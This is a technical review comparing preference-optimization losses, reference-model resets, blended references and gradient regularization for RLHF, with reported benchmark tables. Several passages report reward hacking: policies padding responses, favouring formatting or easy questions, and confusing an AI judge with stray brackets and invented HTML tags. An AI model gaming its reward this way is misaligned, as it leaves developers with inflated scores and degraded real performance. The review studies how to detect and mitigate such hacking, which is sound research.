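Dividing a loss by a positive constant doesn't change which policy minimizes it. When u is positive, the loss divided by β equals

u + log( 1 + exp(−β · u) ) / β

When u is zero or negative, it equals

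log( 1 + exp(β · u) ) / β

In both cases the logarithm lies between 0 and log 2, so the term containing it is at most 0.69/β and vanishes as β grows. What remains is u for pairs that fall short and zero for the rest:

RePO loss = max( 0, g − M )

The paper's proof leaves the factor of β in the gradient, where it grows without limit, and relies on the Adam optimizer to rescale it. Dividing by β first makes that rescaling unnecessary. The table shows how much weight each loss gives a pair, with the factor of β removed.

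| β | Pair 0.3 short of the gap | Pair 0.3 beyond the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Limit (RePO) | 1 | 0 |

RePO ignores any pair that has already reached the gap g. With g = 0.4, the share of ignored pairs rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of a 467-step run.

Removing β this way makes sense if large values work best. Wu and colleagues tested SimPO at β = 1, 3, 5 and 10 on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and its win rate rose with β before levelling off close to RePO's. But on Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama chat models, SimPO did best at β = 1, even though they tried values up to 5. On Qwen mathematics models, its best value was 20, the largest tried. The limit of large β is therefore a good choice for some models and datasets, but not the best for all.

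The remaining setting, g, does much of what β did. As g increased from 0 to 1, the responses moved further apart, while quality first rose and then fell. Wu and colleagues describe performance as "highly sensitive" to g. They tried four values of it, compared with 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. The best value was 0.4 for two set-ups and 0.6 for the other two. Their suggested default of 0.5 lies between these, so a developer using similar data could reasonably start there and skip the search.

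### SimPER and ξ-DPO

SimPER, from 2025, has no hyperparameters in its loss, neither β nor a margin. Its reward is based on perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. A developer still has to choose a learning rate and a training length.

Fan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with SimPER and measured a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 24.3%. They list 20.3% for DPO, 30.2% for SimPO and 33.2% for their own ξ-DPO. SimPER beat DPO without any search over loss hyperparameters. The competing team reused its own learning rate for SimPER, so SimPER might do better with some tuning.

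Leaving β out of a loss can also mean fixing it at an arbitrary value, which can substantially reduce quality. ORPO and ASFT, two losses built on the odds of each response, originally had no β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β and tuned it. On Reddit summaries, this raised ORPO's win rate by 7 points and ASFT's by 43. On chat with the 8B model, the gains were 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

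ξ-DPO cancels β by dividing. Let a(w) and a(l) be the average log-probabilities per token of the two responses. The method uses the ratio

( a(w) − a(l) ) / | a(w) + a(l) |

If the averages are −0.8 and −1.2, the ratio is 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. Multiplying both averages by any positive β leaves the ratio unchanged because β cancels. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and training pushes it up towards a threshold, ξ. The loss is the square of the shortfall from ξ, and a LeakyReLU function greatly reduces the effect of pairs already past the threshold.

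The developer can find ξ without any training runs by running the untrained model over the dataset, computing the ratio for every pair, and taking a high percentile. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for "low-gap" datasets and the 99.9th for "high-gap" ones. They choose between the two based on the strength of the reward model that ranked the responses. Strong reward models can distinguish between responses of similar quality, so they expect these models to produce low-gap data.

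| Dataset | Label | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | ξ used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | high gap | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B, weaker reward model | high gap | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | low gap | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | low gap | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The two Llama datasets have almost the same distribution, yet the method gives them thresholds of 0.90 and 0.35. The value at a given percentile comes from the data, but someone has to choose the percentile, and the distribution is little help in choosing it.

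The choice of percentile can greatly affect the win rate. On the second Llama dataset, switching from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile lowered the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the untrained model's 24.0%, and the model began to repeat itself. On Mistral, using the 95th instead of the 99.9th lowered the win rate from 33.2% to 29.3%. Smaller changes, such as using the 90th instead of the 95th, lowered it by about a point. Anyone unsure of the label could train at both percentiles and compare the results, which would still be a much smaller search than SimPO's.

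The team also tested the rule on a new task, writing database queries, where a program can check the result. A 7B model trained with ξ-DPO at the 95th percentile answered 69.0% correctly, up from 51.0%. SimPO also transferred well, scoring 68.7% with settings from earlier work.

### Did the baselines get an equal search?

In their papers, RePO and ξ-DPO both get better chat scores than DPO and SimPO. The papers list identical SimPO scores for all four set-ups, which makes the two methods easier to compare. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates.

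| Set-up | DPO | SimPO | RePO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, weaker reward model | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | 48.2 or 51.9 | 55.6 | 57.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 75.4 |

The third row has two DPO scores, one from each paper, and the RePO paper's is lower. They differ by 3.7 points, which is more than RePO's lead over SimPO on any of the four set-ups. Fan and colleagues leave RePO out of their comparison, although RePO does slightly better than ξ-DPO in that row.

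SimPO had the largest hyperparameter search of the group. DPO had one of the smallest, and both papers list only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as candidates for its β. In the earlier results, wider searches often found that the best β was below 0.01.

| Search | Settings besides the learning rate | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, in Wu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues | β | 3 |
| DPO, in Pan and colleagues | β | 7 |
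| SimPO, in Wu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues | β and γ | 24 |
| ε-DPO | ε, with a copied β | 3 |
| RePO | g | 4 |
| ξ-DPO | percentile | 2 |

RePO and ξ-DPO therefore need a smaller hyperparameter search than SimPO, but one hardly smaller than the DPO search in the same papers. That DPO search was small, so DPO's reported scores may be lower than fuller tuning would give.

SimPO's advantage over DPO was less consistent when DPO got a wider hyperparameter search. Pan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points on two base models but trailed it by 2.5 and 0.5 points on two instruction-tuned models. They suggest that SimPO's length correction helped less on the instruction-tuned models because the paired responses were closer in length.

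On their 8B chat model, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 26.8% for DPO and 27.7% for SimPO, which has no reference model. The gap is about one standard error, and the comparison favoured DPO, which had 18 runs to SimPO's seven. Whether a loss compared the two responses directly or scored each one separately made more difference than whether it kept a reference model. Losses that compare the responses directly reached 26.8% to 28.3%, while those that score each one separately reached 20.8% to 23.2%.

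### What goes with the reference model

Dropping the reference model saves memory and a pass through a second model for every response. The saving is limited, because a DPO user can compute the reference model's probabilities once before training and store them.

The reference model also makes β interpretable. In DPO, β comes from an objective with a KL penalty, so a developer can relate it to the ideal policy and estimate the results of other penalty strengths by mixing the trained model with its reference. SimPO, RePO, SimPER and ξ-DPO lack this connection to a KL penalty, and their losses don't measure how far the policy has moved, so a developer who cares about that has to measure it separately. Chi-squared preference optimization keeps the reference model but changes the measure of distance.

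Removing the reference model can also make training less stable. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that losses with a reference model were generally more stable as the ratio of learning rate to β changed, though their best scores were no higher. DPO and IPO also did better than the other losses when the starting model had been trained on only 1% to 5% of the usual fine-tuning data. Pan and colleagues cite a higher risk of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities, as a drawback of SimPO.

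The mathematics scores in Wu and colleagues' paper don't show a clear protective effect from DPO's reference model. Llama 3 8B started at 68.7% on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test. After training on the older preference data, it scored 49.8% with DPO, 50.7% with SimPO and 66.5% with RePO, so the reference model did not prevent a large drop. With data from the stronger reward model, the scores were 73.0%, 71.3% and 69.4%, all above the starting point. Changing the preference data shifted the DPO and SimPO scores by more than 20 points, while the two methods never differed by more than two points on the same data.

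## Resetting the reference model

A developer can reset the reference model during a run by copying the current policy into it every R steps. Each reset returns the KL divergence to zero, and the penalty then measures distance from the new copy. The policy can therefore move a long way in stages, even if β is large enough to keep each stage short. The moving average in WARP has a similar effect, but it updates the reference a little at every step.

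### Why teams tried resets

An early related method resets the policy instead of the reference. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), Noukhovitch and colleagues keep a moving average of the policy's weights. At each reset, the policy returns to that average and the average returns to the initial model, which undoes some of the policy's drift. They aimed for higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps, and their method beat all baselines on a film-review sentiment task.

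Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied resets to DPO to address a problem specific to preference losses, and called the result trust-region DPO. DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely and moves the lost probability to text outside the dataset. The loss flattens as the margin h between the two responses grows, and they suspect this makes the shift hard to reverse. A reset returns h to zero and restores the curvature of the loss. In a toy problem with a very small network, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the preference pair, while DPO with resets moved it to the preferred sequence.

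With resets, a developer can no longer save memory by computing the reference model's probabilities once before training, but training took only about 3% longer than with ordinary DPO.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used resets to keep a long reinforcement learning run going. In *Scaling Up RL*, they trained a 1.5B reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, so that the policy barely changed. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, so R was not fixed.

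Their clearest evidence comes from the start of training. When they extended the first stage without a reset, scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings improved the validation scores again. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's stored state, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new reference or the restarted optimizer helped. Later stages also changed the data, the reward or the number of responses per prompt.

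### Why resets should be equivalent to a smaller β

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what resets do to the ideal policy. Suppose each stage continues until it reaches the optimum for its β. The first stage gives

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The second stage uses π₁ as its reference, so it multiplies by the same factor again:

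π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(2 · r(y)/β)

After k stages, separated by k − 1 resets,

πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

This is the ideal policy for a single run without resets at β/k. In the earlier example of a question whose correct answer starts with probability 0.1, resets at β = 1 give:

| Stages | Equivalent β without resets | Probability of the correct answer | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
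|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

After five stages, the KL in the training loss is only 0.04 nats, although the policy is 1.96 nats from the original model. A developer using resets therefore has to track that distance separately. With more resets, the equivalent β approaches zero, and the ideal policy eventually produces only the highest-scoring responses. If the reward model is flawed, the developer still has to decide when to stop.

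The trust-region DPO experiments fit this formula. Gorbatovski and colleagues reached the same KL from the starting model using β = 0.03 with resets and β = 0.01 without. Resetting every 512 steps divided their run of about 1,256 steps into three stages, so the formula predicts the threefold difference in β. The close match is partly luck, because the third stage was less than half as long as the others and DPO may not have reached its optimum in any of them.

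At this equal distance, GPT-4 rated the answers from the model trained with resets higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. This is unexpected if the ideal policies are the same, because a smaller β should then provide everything that resets do.

### The test on Reddit summaries

Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence more directly with reinforcement learning. On the Reddit summarization task, they used a public 8B reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgement. They labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries with it and trained a separate proxy reward model on those labels. They then trained policies against the proxy and evaluated the results with the gold model.

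The team used GRPO and reset the reference every 200 steps. Each score below is the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
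| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points on three models and made almost no difference on the fourth. They also made little difference to DPO. With resets, the 1B Pythia model scored slightly higher than the 2.8B model, so gaps of a point or two probably mean little.

For Pythia 1B, the team compared gold reward with KL from the original model at a range of fixed penalties. No fixed β matched the results with resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and reducing the penalty to β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third, and so on. By the formula, the ideal policy at the end of every stage is the same under this schedule as with resets. The schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets.

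In a further comparison, the equivalence did not extend to gold reward. The team trained Pythia 1B at β = 0.06 without resets and at β = 0.3 with them. After 1,200 steps, or six stages, the formula gives an equivalent β of 0.05 for the run with resets. The two runs earned similar proxy rewards, as expected, but the run with resets earned a much higher gold reward.

This is consistent with the algebra, which holds only if each stage reaches its optimum. Two policies can earn the same proxy reward by writing different summaries, and resets evidently led to summaries that the proxy scored more accurately. The benefit may depend on the task, though, since resets had no consistent advantage over an ordinary KL penalty on a set of general instructions, which the next section covers.

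### Flat peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues favour an explanation based on the shape of the proxy reward around the policy. Two nearly identical summaries should have similar true quality, so a proxy that gives them very different scores must be wrong about at least one. A policy on a narrow peak, where small changes greatly reduce the reward, is therefore more likely to be exploiting an error than a policy on a broad plateau.

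They measured how this changed while training Pythia 1B. Just after a reset, the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training calls for) became much larger, and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. They also nudged the model's weights in 32 random directions and recorded the largest drop in reward. This drop also shrank, which indicates a flatter peak. The proxy predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately on the policy's own summaries, so the next stage began from a point where the proxy was more reliable.

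On this account, a reset helps because it keeps the policy near the reliable region it has just found. A decaying β weakens the pull towards the original model but does not keep the policy in that region. The team suggests that DPO gains little from resets because it has no separate reward model whose narrow peaks it could exploit.

The earlier explanations fit these results less well. If the only problem were that the KL term came to dominate the loss, as in *Scaling Up RL*, a smaller or decaying β should have worked as well. The concern about DPO lowering the probability of both responses doesn't apply to GRPO, which trains on responses the policy has just written. But the evidence for flat peaks is mostly a correlation within training runs, and the supporting proof assumes continuous actions with a Gaussian distribution, which doesn't hold for text. The team then tested the idea by penalizing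 the size of the gradient directly.

### Counting the search

Resets did not remove the search over β. Ackermann and colleagues list these values for the two Pythia models:

| Model | β for GRPO | β for GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 |

That is ten settings without resets and nine with them, so resets save one run. But each run with resets needs more steps, because the reward has to level off and the gradient has to shrink before each reset. These extra steps could easily use more compute than the skipped run would have.

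Resets also add a hyperparameter to tune, R, the number of steps between resets. Over 1,500 steps on Pythia 1B, larger values of R generally gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL. The team chose 200 because 400 required too much compute. A larger R also means fewer stages and therefore a larger equivalent β, so some of the improvement could come from the stronger overall penalty.

The best R can vary widely between set-ups. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 2.8B Pythia model on human dialogue preferences and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of ordinary DPO on 500 prompts. The number of resets below follows from their dataset and batch size. The remaining comparisons were ties.

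| R | Resets in the run | Wins with resets (%) | Wins for ordinary DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19 | 29.6 | 51.0 |
| 128 | 9 | 39.8 | 40.0 |
| 256 | 4 | 41.0 | 35.0 |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8 | 34.2 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Resetting every 64 steps was clearly harmful, while the results in the last three rows are too close to rank. On Llama 3 8B, however, resetting with R = 32 raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 18.2% to 27.7% for a model built on the base version, and from 40.3% to 42.8% for the instruction-tuned version. Those runs used a smaller dataset, enough for only about 478 steps, so R = 512 would have produced no resets. A developer who copies R from another project should at least check how many resets it produces.

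The equivalence suggests a way to save runs. At β = 0.3, the first six stages correspond to β = 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.075, 0.06 and 0.05. A developer could save the model at the end of each stage, have people or a trusted judge compare the six, and keep the best. One long run would replace part of a sweep. But the saved models would not show how models trained at those fixed β values would turn out, because the Reddit experiments showed that the two kinds of model can differ greatly in gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues still tuned the starting β separately.

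### Blending the old and new references

A reset discards the original reference completely, whereas *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping part of it. The paper starts from a conflict in PPO between the limit on how far each update can move the policy from its current version and the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the initial model. As the current and initial models grow apart, fewer policies are close to both.

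Their method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), replaces the two restrictions with a weighted penalty:

β × ( α × KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) × KL(π ‖ πₜ) )

Here π₀ is the initial model and πₜ is the current policy. The sum is equivalent to a single KL penalty whose reference is proportional to π₀^α · πₜ^(1−α), the same kind of geometric mixture that DeRa uses. With α = 1 the reference stays fixed, and with α = 0 it resets at every update.

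For values in between, the effective penalty does not fade to zero. If every update reached its ideal policy, training would settle on a policy π that satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · π(y)^(1−α) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing both sides by π(y)^(1−α) and taking the power 1/α gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / (αβ) )

In the long run, DAR should therefore resemble ordinary training with a penalty of αβ. At α = 0, nothing limits the total distance, and in the team's experiments this setting led to reward hacking. The responses became needlessly long, and 8% never ended properly. The formula is approximate because DAR also rescales the rewards in each batch and caps the weight of any one response.

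With a 7B model and an AI judge supplying the rewards, DAR averaged a 92.4% win rate against the initial model across three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. GPT-4 Turbo judged these comparisons. But DAR also replaces the usual reinforcement learning update with a form of supervised fine-tuning that gives better responses more weight, so the blended reference may not account for the whole gain.

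A test within PPO has a similar problem. Adding the second penalty while keeping PPO's usual limit on updates raised the win rate on helpfulness from 80.9% to 90.4%, but that version also used three times the learning rate and made one pass over each batch instead of four.

He and colleagues plot reward against KL by fixing α at 0.1 and sweeping β. DAR outperforms the other methods in these plots, but they measure its KL from the blended reference. At α = 0.1, distance from the initial model has only a tenth of the weight in that measure. DAR's policies may therefore be further from the initial model than the plots suggest, and its results are not directly comparable with those of methods that use a fixed reference.

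Outside those plots, the team could tune both coefficients. It lists four candidate values of β and five of α, or 20 combinations if it tried them all, compared with five or six values of β for each of the standard methods. It chose α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 when an AI judge supplied the rewards, and 0.5 for both when a trained reward model did. The product αβ, which sets the ideal long-run penalty, was 50 times larger with the reward model.

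## Penalizing the gradient instead of the distance

If resets help because they leave the policy on a flat part of the reward, a developer could aim for flatness directly, without a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues tried this by penalizing the size of the gradient, a technique called gradient regularization. In most of their experiments it worked better than a KL penalty, but developers still have to tune its strength, γ.

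A KL penalty discourages all text that the reference model would rarely write, even if some of that text is good and the reward model scores it accurately. Ideally, training would maximize

expected reward − γ × (the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses)

Nobody can compute that loss during ordinary training, because it would take new preference labels for every batch. Ackermann and colleagues replace it with a quantity that training already produces:

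expected reward − γ × ‖gradient of the expected reward‖²

The gradient has one component for each of the network's weights, and its length measures how quickly the expected reward changes as the weights move.

### Why a small gradient might mean an accurate reward

The argument for this replacement has three steps:

1. Small gradients favour flat peaks. Between two nearby settings of the weights, the reward changes by at most the distance between them times the largest gradient along the way. If gradients are small throughout a region, moving the weights a little costs little reward.
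2. On a flat peak, similar responses earn similar rewards. Moving the weights slightly changes what the policy writes, so a reward that tolerates small changes in the weights should also tolerate small changes in the responses.
3. If similar responses earn very different rewards, the reward model is wrong about at least one of them.

The last step comes with a formula. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most m, but the reward model puts them more than K apart, with K larger than m. If a fraction P of the policy's response pairs are like this, the reward model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

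2 × (σ(K) − σ(m))² × P

With m = 1 and K = 3, a labeler would prefer the better response at most 73% of the time, while the reward model assigns one response a probability above 95%. If one pair in ten is like this, the excess loss is at least 0.01. That is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from random guessing, so the formula guarantees only a modest error.

Sharp differences in reward between similar responses imply errors, but a reward model can also be wrong without them. If it overrates long answers, for instance, it may do so for nearly all of them, and the policy could settle on padded text in a region where the reward is flat but incorrect. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour such regions and could then even cause reward hacking, though they did not see this happen. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, was titled *Gradient Regularization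 Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*. The current title replaces "Prevents" with "Mitigates", which fits the evidence better.

The proof assumes that actions are continuous and Gaussian, which isn't true of text. This assumption comes from a 2025 result by Lee and Yoon about continuous control, where a policy might choose how hard to push a robot's joint. The proof also requires the proxy reward's slope to change gradually and the true reward not to jump between neighbouring actions. Text has no agreed measure of the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it by meaning, perhaps using the model's internal representations. They concede that mathematics may still break the assumption about the true reward, since "12" and "13" are nearly the same answer but only one can be right.

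The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. In one, the team trained a 0.5B Qwen model on the Reddit summarization task at several values of γ and had the gold model label 4,096 pairs of the policy's summaries. Stronger regularization lowered the reward model's loss on these pairs. At high strengths, the loss fell below its value at the start of training, which the team did not see with a KL penalty or resets. This is better evidence than the correlations from the reset experiments, because here the team changed the regularization and the reward model's accuracy changed with it.

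### One update, step by step

Computing the penalty's exact effect on the weights would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, studied a cheaper approximation that needs only one extra gradient. Applied to GRPO, it works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of responses, score them, and compute the gradient of the loss, g₁. The loss is the negative of the reward objective, so lowering it raises the reward.
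2. Shift the weights by ε × g₁, where ε is a small number. This moves them in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights, using the same responses and rewards. Call it g₂.
4. Restore the original weights and update them using g₁ + γ × (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

If the gradient barely changes over the shift, g₂ is close to g₁ and the update is almost the same as usual, but the two gradients differ where the loss curves sharply, and the extra term then steers the weights towards smaller gradients. The paper's written update rule has γ/2 where its pseudocode has γ, so a value of γ chosen for one formula has to be converted before it is used in the other.

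The combined gradient can also be written as

(1 − γ/ε) × g₁ + (γ/ε) × g₂

Ackermann and colleagues used ε = 0.001 throughout. In their mathematics experiments γ was also 0.001, so g₁ cancels and the update is g₂. This closely resembles sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an established method that shifts the weights by a fixed distance instead of in proportion to the gradient. At γ = 0.03, which they used for some chat models, the update is 30 × g₂ − 29 × g₁, so small errors in either gradient can have large effects. They clip both gradients, and then the combined one, to stop occasional spikes from destabilizing training.

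They also take two shortcuts. Strictly, the shifted policy should generate its own responses before the second gradient is computed, but reusing the old ones avoids almost doubling the running time. They also shift only the transformer blocks, not the input embeddings or output layer. On Reddit summaries with a 1B Pythia model, the best win rate over four values of γ was 58.4% with both shortcuts, 53.0% with new responses, and 53.6% when they shifted all the weights. Each setting had only one seed, so these tests suggest that the shortcuts do no harm, but aren't enough to suggest that they help.

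### Why γ has no formula like the one for β

β determines the ideal policy, but γ does not. At the exact top of a peak the gradient is zero, however sharp the peak, so the penalty there is zero too. With exact gradients and unlimited training, the highest peak would still be the best place to end up for any γ. In the earlier example of a question with one correct answer, β = 1 keeps that answer's ideal probability at 0.23. Under a gradient penalty of any strength, the ideal probability is 1.

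Gradient regularization can still favour flat peaks. Real training never stays exactly at the top of a peak, because batches differ and each update moves the weights a little. At the same small distance from the top, a peak with ten times the curvature has a gradient ten times as large and a penalty a hundred times as large. γ therefore affects the path training takes and which peak it settles near, both of which are much harder to predict than the ideal policy at a given β. Dymetman's formula converts a target share of valid answers into a value of β, but there is no equivalent formula for γ.

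γ also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the squared gradient 100 times as large, so γ has to be divided by 10 to preserve the balance between reward and penalty (β would have to be multiplied by 10). The length of the gradient also depends on the network's size and architecture, which gives the best γ a further reason to vary between models.

### Results with a learned reward model

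Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, using Qwen2.5 models. They trained a reward model on pairs of responses labelled by GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the trained policies against reference answers. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy exploits the reward model's errors in imitating that judge, not whether people would like the answers. The scores are win rates in percent.

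| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Resets with a KL penalty | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularization performed best at every model size. It beat the KL penalty by 1.6 points on the two smaller models and by 6.4 on the largest. Training without any regularization achieved almost nothing at 0.5B and 1.5B, so some regularization clearly mattered. All the runs used early stopping based on win rate, so γ alone did not have to determine when training stopped.

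For the 1.5B model, the team repeated the whole process, including supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and the tuning of each method, with three seeds. The 1.5B scores above come from seed 2. The table gives win rates and training time up to early stopping, on eight Nvidia GH200 GPUs.

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1%, 29.9 min | 27.6%, 41.1 min | 38.5%, 19.8 min | 30.4%, 30.3 min |
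| Resets | 22.3%, 32.9 min | 27.1%, 35.4 min | 42.4%, 14.8 min | 30.6%, 27.7 min |
| Gradient regularization | 28.3%, 22.1 min | 29.2%, 8.5 min | 40.2%, 17.3 min | 32.6%, 16.0 min |

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty on all three seeds, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, and took about half as long on average. Resets did best on seed 3, which had the most accurate reward model, and were also faster there. This fits the team's explanation, since a better reward model has fewer errors to exploit. But the KL penalty's win rate varied by more than 13 points across seeds, so the quality of the fine-tuned model and the reward model mattered far more than the choice of regularization.

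Some of the time saved may come from a higher learning rate rather than from flatter peaks. The team tried three learning rates for each method and chose 5 × 10⁻⁶ for gradient regularization and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the others. If gradient regularization makes the higher rate safe, that is an advantage, but a developer who keeps the old rate may not save as much time.

### Mathematics with a rule-based reward

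The team next trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and used a program to check the answers. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, and following the formatting rules earned up to 3 more. Test accuracy is in percent, and the 0.5B model's scores are means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 72.9 |
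| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 ± 1.0 | 75.7 |

The KL penalty did worse than no penalty, and gradient regularization did better than both. At 0.5B, the unregularized policy followed the formatting rules more closely but got fewer answers right. The team considers this mild reward hacking, in which the policy concentrates on the easier part of the reward.

On MATH, a harder collection of problems, a 1.5B model scored 46.3% before training, 54.8% after plain GRPO and 57.6% with gradient regularization. This comparison did not include a KL penalty. The team also grouped the questions by how well the untrained model did on each category and difficulty level. The next table shows how accuracy changed between steps 250 and 1,000.

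| Untrained model's accuracy | No regularization | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 15.2 → 14.3 | 15.4 → 16.2 |
| 20–40% | 39.0 → 37.6 | 39.8 → 41.8 |
| 40–60% | 57.7 → 56.2 | 57.9 → 58.7 |
| 60–80% | 76.2 → 73.9 | 75.7 → 76.5 |
| Over 80% | 87.0 → 87.9 | 87.9 → 89.2 |

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the unregularized policy hacks the reward by focusing on easy questions. Their results only partly support this. Accuracy rose on the easiest group and fell on the other four, but it fell most on the second-easiest group. General instability late in training could produce a similar pattern. Whatever the cause, gradient regularization kept accuracy improving on all five groups.

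### Mathematics with an AI judge

The gains were largest in a later GSM8K experiment that replaced the program's correctness check with a judge model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The judge was given the question and the correct answer, and scored the policy's response from 1 to 5.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 55.5 |
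| Gradient regularization | 41.0 ± 2.8 | 67.8 |

Without regularization, the 1.5B model ended far below its starting accuracy. In the 0.5B runs, the policy learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy fell. The gradient grew as the hacking began, as the theory predicts. Both penalties prevented the worst of this, and gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 12 to 17 points. Even with gradient regularization, models trained with the judge scored lower than those trained with a rule-based program, by 15 points at 0.5B and 8 at 1.5B.

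*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) offers some independent support for a link between gradients and hacking. Its method, GRIFT, groups responses by patterns in their gradients. In one mathematics setting, it reliably detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, well before hacking became dominant around step 20. But detecting hacking from gradient patterns doesn't show that penalizing a gradient's length would prevent it.

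### The cost of a second gradient

Gradient regularization adds little time when the slowest part of training is generating responses. In the MATH runs on eight GH200 GPUs, generation took 7.4 seconds per step. The update took 60 milliseconds without gradient regularization and 150 with it, so the whole step became about 1.2% longer. The percentage increase would be larger for short responses, which take less time to generate. A KL penalty also adds time, because it needs a forward pass through the reference model.

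The method can also save compute by making a weaker judge usable. On GSM8K, a 0.5B policy trained with gradient regularization and the 1.5B judge reached about the same accuracy as one trained without regularization and with a 4B judge. Training took 84 minutes with the smaller judge and 88 with the larger one. The time saved is trivial, but a developer who can't run a larger judge may find this useful.

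### Does γ need a smaller search?

For AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues list these candidate values:

| Model | γ, gradient regularization | β, KL penalty | β, resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 |
| 1.5B | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| 3B | 0.003 | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |

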